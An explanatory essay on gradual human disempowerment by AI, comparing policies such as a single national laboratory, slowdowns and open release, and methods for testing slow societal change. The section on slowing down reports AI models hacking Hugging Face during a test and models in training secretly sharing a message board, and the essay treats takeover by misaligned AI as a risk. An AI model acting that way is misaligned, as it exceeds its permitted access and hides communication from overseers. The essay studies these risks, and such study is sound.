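*Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* announced a third meeting in Berkeley for 23 and 24 May 2026. One theme was whether any stable political system could preserve human values that bring no competitive advantage. Paul Christiano was due to speak on "A typical, reasonably-good future" and David Krueger on how a pause in AGI development might work. As of October 2026, no summary of the meeting's conclusions appears to be public.

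### One national laboratory

Even a widely shared vision of the future might conflict with efforts to reduce other AI risks. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the 2025 paper, treats gradual disempowerment as a danger even to societies that survive more sudden threats. A policy that helps a society survive those threats can still leave it worse off overall.

In Douglas's example of a single national laboratory, researchers would have no domestic rivals to race against, so they could spend longer on safety tests, though foreign rivals might still hurry them. Criminals would have fewer systems to steal or abuse. But whoever controlled the laboratory could use it to seize power, and no one outside would have comparable AI to resist them. Even without a coup, citizens could lose influence because the government would control the most valuable technology in the economy.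 Douglas also expects less "societal hardening", presumably because people outside the laboratory would have less experience of advanced AI and fewer chances to build defences against it.

The invented figures below show how these effects could combine. Each percentage is the chance that a danger happens if none of the dangers listed above it has happened.

| Danger | Several companies | One national laboratory |
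|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | 10% | 6% |
| Catastrophic misuse | 4% | 2% |
| Coup | 2% | 6% |
| Gradual disempowerment | 20% | 25% |
| Chance of avoiding all four | 68% | 65% |

The laboratory raises the chance of avoiding the first three dangers from about 85 to 87 per cent, but it lowers the chance of avoiding all four because it raises the risk of gradual disempowerment to 25 per cent. If it raised that risk only to 21 per cent, it would be the better choice. Someone who ignored gradual disempowerment would choose the laboratory in either case.

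The calculation also treats every danger as equally bad. With these figures, the laboratory is the better choice for anyone who thinks a coup is less than about a quarter as bad as each of the other outcomes. People disagree widely about how these outcomes compare. Douglas would prefer a "brief period of pseudo-dictatorship" to the end of humanity, but would accept a somewhat higher risk of humanity ending to avoid the pseudo-dictatorship. A government could also reduce the conflict by requiring several independent bodies to approve any major use of the laboratory's AI, which would make a coup harder without restarting the race between companies.

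### Slowing down and open release

In 2026 a public letter called for preparations to "pace the frontier", or slow the most advanced AI development if necessary. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people became more alarmed after OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then discovered that models in training had shared what amounted to a message board for months.

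A slowdown would give researchers more time to find such problems, and give voters more time to strengthen institutions while the economy still needs people. But a six-month pause might achieve little, because democratic reform can take much longer. Ireland's route to its abortion referendum took nineteen months. If only the leading companies slowed down, their competitors would catch up, which would make power less concentrated but give more groups the most dangerous systems.

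If only some countries slowed AI development, economic power could shift to the rest, as with other limits on AI. A global slowdown would need inspectors with access to data centres everywhere, and a government that exempted its own military projects could end up with far better AI than anyone else. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that a world in which people keep meaningful agency depends on a security system that keeps competing powers reasonably stable. On that view, an agreement to slow down would do the most good if it also made rivals less afraid of one another.

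Open release, where a developer lets anyone download and modify a model, has nearly the opposite effects of a national laboratory. It makes a coup harder, because the plotters' opponents also have capable AI, and citizens can have AI delegates that no company can switch off. But users can remove safeguards, and a developer can't recall a model that someone uses to plan a biological attack. Rival developers can also build on the model, which may speed up the race. Open release could also worsen gradual disempowerment, since a ban on self-supporting AI systems would be very hard to enforce if anyone could build one at home.

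At the July 2025 workshop, Stephen Casper discussed practices that could reduce the dangers of open models after they have spread widely. If these practices can prevent most misuse, open release looks attractive to anyone worried about coups. Otherwise, Greenblatt's proposal to let outside firms retrain models without publishing them might keep many of the benefits at lower risk.

### Questions of value and questions of fact

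Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone could predict the effects of each policy. Evidence can't settle how much extra risk of extinction is worth accepting to avoid a dictatorship, whether a comfortable life without power is good enough, or how to weigh future generations against people who are ill now. Douglas notes that some people would accept more risk to humanity's whole future if it gave their ailing grandparents a better chance of advanced medical treatment. The successor view depends partly on evidence, since research might show whether AI systems are conscious, but whether they should succeed humanity is a question of values.

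Researchers can study many of the remaining questions. They could compare safety testing in industries with one developer and industries with several, and use historical cases to test whether states treat their citizens better when they have only one serious rival. Security researchers could measure how much effort it takes to remove an open model's safeguards. Social scientists could give randomly chosen people detailed descriptions of the four futures and a weekend to question experts, then ask them which future they prefer. Politicians would learn which losses of influence people would accept, although the results wouldn't prove that the most popular future was the best one.

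## How can claims about slow, society-wide change be tested in time?

Finding out whether society is losing the ability to choose its future could take decades, and by then it might be too late to act on the answer. No society has ever stopped needing its people, so nobody has seen the predicted end state. Researchers also can't compare our civilisation with another that never built AI, because there is only one.

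Early data are hard to interpret because both sides expect many of the same things. Duvenaud told Wiblin that in the short run the change would probably look very good for the average person, with cheaper goods and much better services. People who think automation is harmless expect this too, so falling prices in 2027 would not be evidence for either view over the other.

A useful test needs an outcome on which the two sides disagree. Duvenaud, for example, expects politicians to promise that people will keep overseeing AI and then break that promise. Someone who thinks elections will keep working would expect governments to keep such promises about as often as others. Political scientists who track campaign pledges find that governing parties usually fulfil more than half of them, at least in part, which provides a baseline.

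Suppose the optimists expect governments to keep 60 per cent of their oversight pledges and the pessimists expect 20 per cent. If governments kept only two of the first ten, that result would be (0.2/0.6)² × (0.8/0.4)⁸, or about 28, times as likely under the pessimists' forecast as under the optimists'. Someone who had given the pessimists a 20 per cent chance of being right, and the optimists 80 per cent, should now give the pessimists about 88 per cent. This calculation assumes that the ten pledges are independent, but one lobbying campaign could cause governments to break several. Broken pledges would show only that voters had lost so far, and voters might still recover.

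### What the available methods can establish

The table compares six ways of gathering evidence. The times are rough guesses for a study that starts now.

| Method | Can establish | Cannot establish | First useful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing regions or firms that adopt AI at different times | Local effects of adoption | Effects that reach everyone at once | 2–4 years |
| Historical comparison | Whether a mechanism has operated before | What a state does when it needs nobody | 1–2 years |
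| Simulated societies of AI agents | What can follow from given assumptions | Whether real people would act the same way | Months |
| Models trained only on old text | Whether a forecasting method would have worked in the past | Whether it works in a very different world | 1–2 years |
| Forecasting questions with fixed resolution | Who predicts near-term events well | Who is right about 2050 | 1–3 years |
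| Expert surveys | What experts believe and where they disagree | Whether they are right | Under a year |

### Places that adopt AI at different times

Suppose welfare offices in some counties start using AI to decide claims. The share of rejected applicants who win on appeal falls from 30 to 24 per cent there, and from 31 to 29 per cent in counties without AI. The fall is 4 percentage points larger in the counties with AI, and AI may have caused that difference. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful if the early adopters were short of staff or money. Choosing by lottery which offices get AI first would solve that problem.

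The subtraction also removes anything that affects every county. If AI companies persuaded the national parliament to narrow the right of appeal, applicants would win less often everywhere and the comparison would show no effect. This limitation is serious because the changes that matter most for gradual disempowerment are national or global. Comparisons between firms have a related flaw, because a hammer factory without robots loses customers to competitors that have them, so it doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had automated.

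These comparisons will also become harder to make. Once every county uses AI, there will be no comparison group, and nobody will be able to go back and collect records from before the counties adopted it.

### History and simulated societies

Historical cases like that of the samurai are numerous enough to support almost any conclusion, so researchers should publish a rule for choosing cases before looking at the outcomes. For example, they might include every group that a state has stopped relying on for soldiers since 1700. Even a fair sample would be small. If it contained 15 groups and all of them had kept their property, the true risk of losing it could still be as high as 18 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

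Researchers can simulate a village or small economy of language-model agents, then change one rule and run the simulation again. This lets them compare outcomes with and without the change, which they can't do with real history. Duvenaud is pleased with this work because it is much more detailed than ordinary economic models, though he calls the simulations "ridiculously oversimplified".

Simulated agents can be fairly similar to real people in some respects. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The agents predicted the interviewees' survey answers about 85 per cent as accurately as the interviewees reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But the survey concerned life today. In a simulated future where the government no longer needs taxpayers, an agent playing the finance minister might cut welfare because a real minister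 would, or because the underlying model was trained on a lot of fiction about heartless machines.

Simulations are more useful for finding gaps in an argument than for predicting what will happen. If a simulation is designed to make people lose their influence, that outcome would show only that the argument is coherent, but if people kept their influence anyway, proponents would have to explain which step of the argument had failed.

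### Models that know nothing after 1930

Forecasting questions with clear answers may not capture what matters. Duvenaud, for instance, doubts that the share of people in work is the right thing to ask about. He would rather ask for a newspaper headline from the future or a future leader's Wikipedia page. Language models can write these, but he expects them to do it badly without scaffolding (the prompts, tools and extra training that developers add to a model). A predicted headline for 2035 also can't be checked until then.

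His solution, which Carl Shulman had suggested earlier on the same podcast, is to develop the scaffolding on the past:

1. Train a model only on text from before a chosen date, such as 1931.
2. Measure how likely the model considers real headlines from 1940.
3. Adjust the scaffolding until the model does better.
4. Add the same scaffolding to a model trained on text up to 2025, and ask it about 2035.

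Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) took the first step in *Introducing talkie*, which announced a model with 13 billion parameters trained only on English text from before 1931. Its 260 billion training tokens (words or parts of words) come from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. The model list from talkie-lm, *talkie 13b*, also includes a twin trained on modern text, with the same design and amount of training computation. Comparing the two could help show whether a bad forecast comes from a weak model or from old training text.

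Levine and his co-authors measured how surprising talkie found short descriptions of historical events from different decades. One common measure of surprise is the number of bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one letter:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) / length in bytes

At 1 bit per byte, a 50-letter headline has a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. At 1.2 bits per byte, its probability is 2⁻⁶⁰, about a thousand times lower. Small differences in the score can therefore mean large differences in probability, but some of these differences come from wording. A model trained on text up to 1930 would give the word "television" a low probability in a headline even if it rated the event itself as likely. Researchers could control for wording by comparing pairs of headlines that use similar words to describe opposite outcomes.

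Talkie's predictions are poor. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, its answers describe a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. These failures don't refute the proposal, which assumes that unaided models forecast badly. But it depends on scaffolding making their forecasts much better, and the developers had not yet built proper forecasting tests when they announced Talkie in April 2026.

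Later knowledge can also leak into the training text, for example through a modern introduction to an old book. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for this with 2,344 events dated between 1700 and 2025. For several historical models, surprise began to rise around the date their training text was supposed to end and was higher for later events, as expected if little leaked. The researchers also tested the models with questions about the events. A model may fail questions about later events simply because it recalls events poorly, so it must first be able to answer questions about earlier ones.

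Modern models raise the same problem when researchers test them on recent events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's real cutoff can be a few months later than its developer states. User feedback collected after the cutoff and the standing instructions that developers attach to a model can also leak a little information about later events. It is safer to test a model only on events from after its release, provided nobody has updated those instructions since.

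A more basic problem is that the twentieth century happened only once. Researchers could test a model on thousands of headlines from the 1940s, but a large share would be about the same war. The researchers also know how that war ended, so they might unintentionally build scaffolding that predicts it and little else. And all the headlines come from a time when states needed workers and soldiers. Success on them would be a good reason to trust the method for 2035, but a much weaker one if states no longer need people by then.

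### What 272 experts think

Surveys are faster, and one large survey asked about something close to gradual disempowerment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round.

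The experts considered 24 risks over the five years to 2030. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. They made each estimate twice, first assuming that nobody would add new safeguards, then assuming that governments and organisations would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

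One of the 24 risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", in which people hand key decisions to AI, or AI makes decisions that reduce human control, and people might feel disempowered or lose the ability to shape their lives. The experts rated dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information as the five most severe risks. Loss of agency was not in that top five, nor in the top five when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. Even with pragmatic safeguards, though, they gave every risk at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Loss of agency was not among the five risks above 10 per cent.

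The ranking is weak evidence about gradual disempowerment, partly because the survey stops at 2030. A process that does most of its damage in the 2040s should score low. One expert chose loss of agency as a top concern because it would be neglected over the five years to 2030, even though those years might offer all the leverage for avoiding the worst outcomes. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture a catastrophic attack than a catastrophic social change.

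The survey also split the hypothesis across categories. An expert who feared that a few AI companies would take over the economy could have recorded that under power centralisation, which experts gave an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe without new safeguards. Experts also interpreted the loss of agency category differently. One allowed a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe because of gradual disempowerment and values becoming locked in, while another was thinking of suicides among people who rely on AI for emotional support. These differences make an average of their answers hard to interpret.

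The experts agreed most about who is vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90 per cent of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and most were exactly on it. By that standard, the experts reached consensus on 81 per cent of the ratings where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14 per cent where it was "moderately vulnerable". The study did not test for consensus on severity, and the experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophes were. Their top concerns also varied. When each expert picked three risks, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8 per cent picked, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected for each risk if they had picked at random.

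The panel was probably biased towards concern, since some experts nominated themselves and people who study a danger tend to think disaster is more likely than skilled general forecasters do. That bias matters less if the same people answer every year. A repeat survey would be more relevant here if it asked about the next 20 years and treated collective influence as a separate risk.

### Why standard risk models don't fit

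Engineers who assess nuclear reactors have a more systematic method than polling experts. They pick a failure, such as damage to the reactor core, and work out which combinations of broken parts and human mistakes could cause it. They then estimate the probability of each and combine the estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to ask what a similar method for AI would require. It finds that the established methods transfer poorly because they require someone to list the possible failures in advance, which nobody can do for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings.

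Their scope is narrower than gradual disempowerment. It covers AI-enabled cyberattacks and weapons and parts of the loss-of-control problem, but not job losses, though they think some of the lessons may carry over. The obstacles are greater for gradual disempowerment. A cyberattack succeeds at a recognisable moment, but people may lose control of their government without it happening on any particular day. Reactor engineers can also check their estimates against decades of records on pumps and valves, but no comparable records exist for whole societies.

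Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks as one way to combine limited evidence. These are diagrams of causes and effects, with probabilities that researchers update as new data come in. A standard network can't contain a loop, so a modeller would have to represent the feedback between the economy, culture and the state year by year, with each system's condition one year affecting all three the next.

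Even a crude version of the model needs 162 probabilities. If human influence in each of the three systems can be high, medium or low, there are 27 possible combinations in any year. For each combination, the modeller needs two probabilities per system (the third follows because they add up to 1), even if those probabilities stay the same from year to year. Experts would have to guess nearly all of them, and Jackson and her co-authors point out that experts find it difficult to give well-calibrated values. A model of one link, such as whether people who lose a skill then delegate more, would be easier to fill with real data and to check.

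### How much time is there?

In a forecast published in April 2026 and updated in August, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to automate coding around 2028. The median expert in a June 2026 report from the Forecasting Research Institute expects AGI around 2050. These forecasts disagree less than the dates suggest, because AI could automate coding long before it can do most other jobs. The institute's definition of AGI is also demanding, since it requires AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

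The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 per cent likely. The forecast therefore implies roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, half of that 80 per cent.

Research results are useful for as long as people can still act on them, so neither date is the deadline. That time could last until well after AGI if governments continue to depend on human police and voters, or end earlier if governments come to rely on AI systems that they can't easily remove. Duvenaud thinks there may be a long, comfortable period in which people have already lost much of their influence but nothing forces them to deal with the loss. Even accurate evidence might not change anything if it arrived during that period.

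A study's expected value depends on how informative it would be and how likely it is to finish while people can still act on the results. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that people will be unable to act by 2037 should choose a ten-year study over a quick one that is almost certain to finish before then only if the longer study would be at least twice as informative. If they put that chance at 10 per cent, the longer study would need to be only about 11 per cent more informative.

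People who expect time to run out around 2030 should favour simulations, historical models, repeated surveys and forecasting questions that resolve by 2028. They could also start randomised trials in offices that are about to adopt AI, as long as the first results come within two years. Historical research could also be done in time if it were limited to a few dozen cases.

If researchers have until 2050, slower methods become much more attractive. They could follow the same towns and workers for a decade, or compare countries that automate at different speeds. They could also measure whether policy follows public opinion over several four-year periods, which would help distinguish a lasting decline in the public's influence from one unresponsive government.

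Recording how institutions work today is worthwhile under either forecast, because nobody can do it later. For example, 200 local councils could log how often residents' objections change a planning decision, before any of the councils use AI to assess objections. If researchers published the figures every year, the project would be useful by 2028 and more useful by 2040.

Legislators could save more time by deciding in advance how to respond to test results. A law could require benefits offices to test whether staff catch errors planted in the AI's work, and to suspend the use of AI in any office where staff catch fewer than half. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but offices could act before researchers settle whether humanity is losing control.
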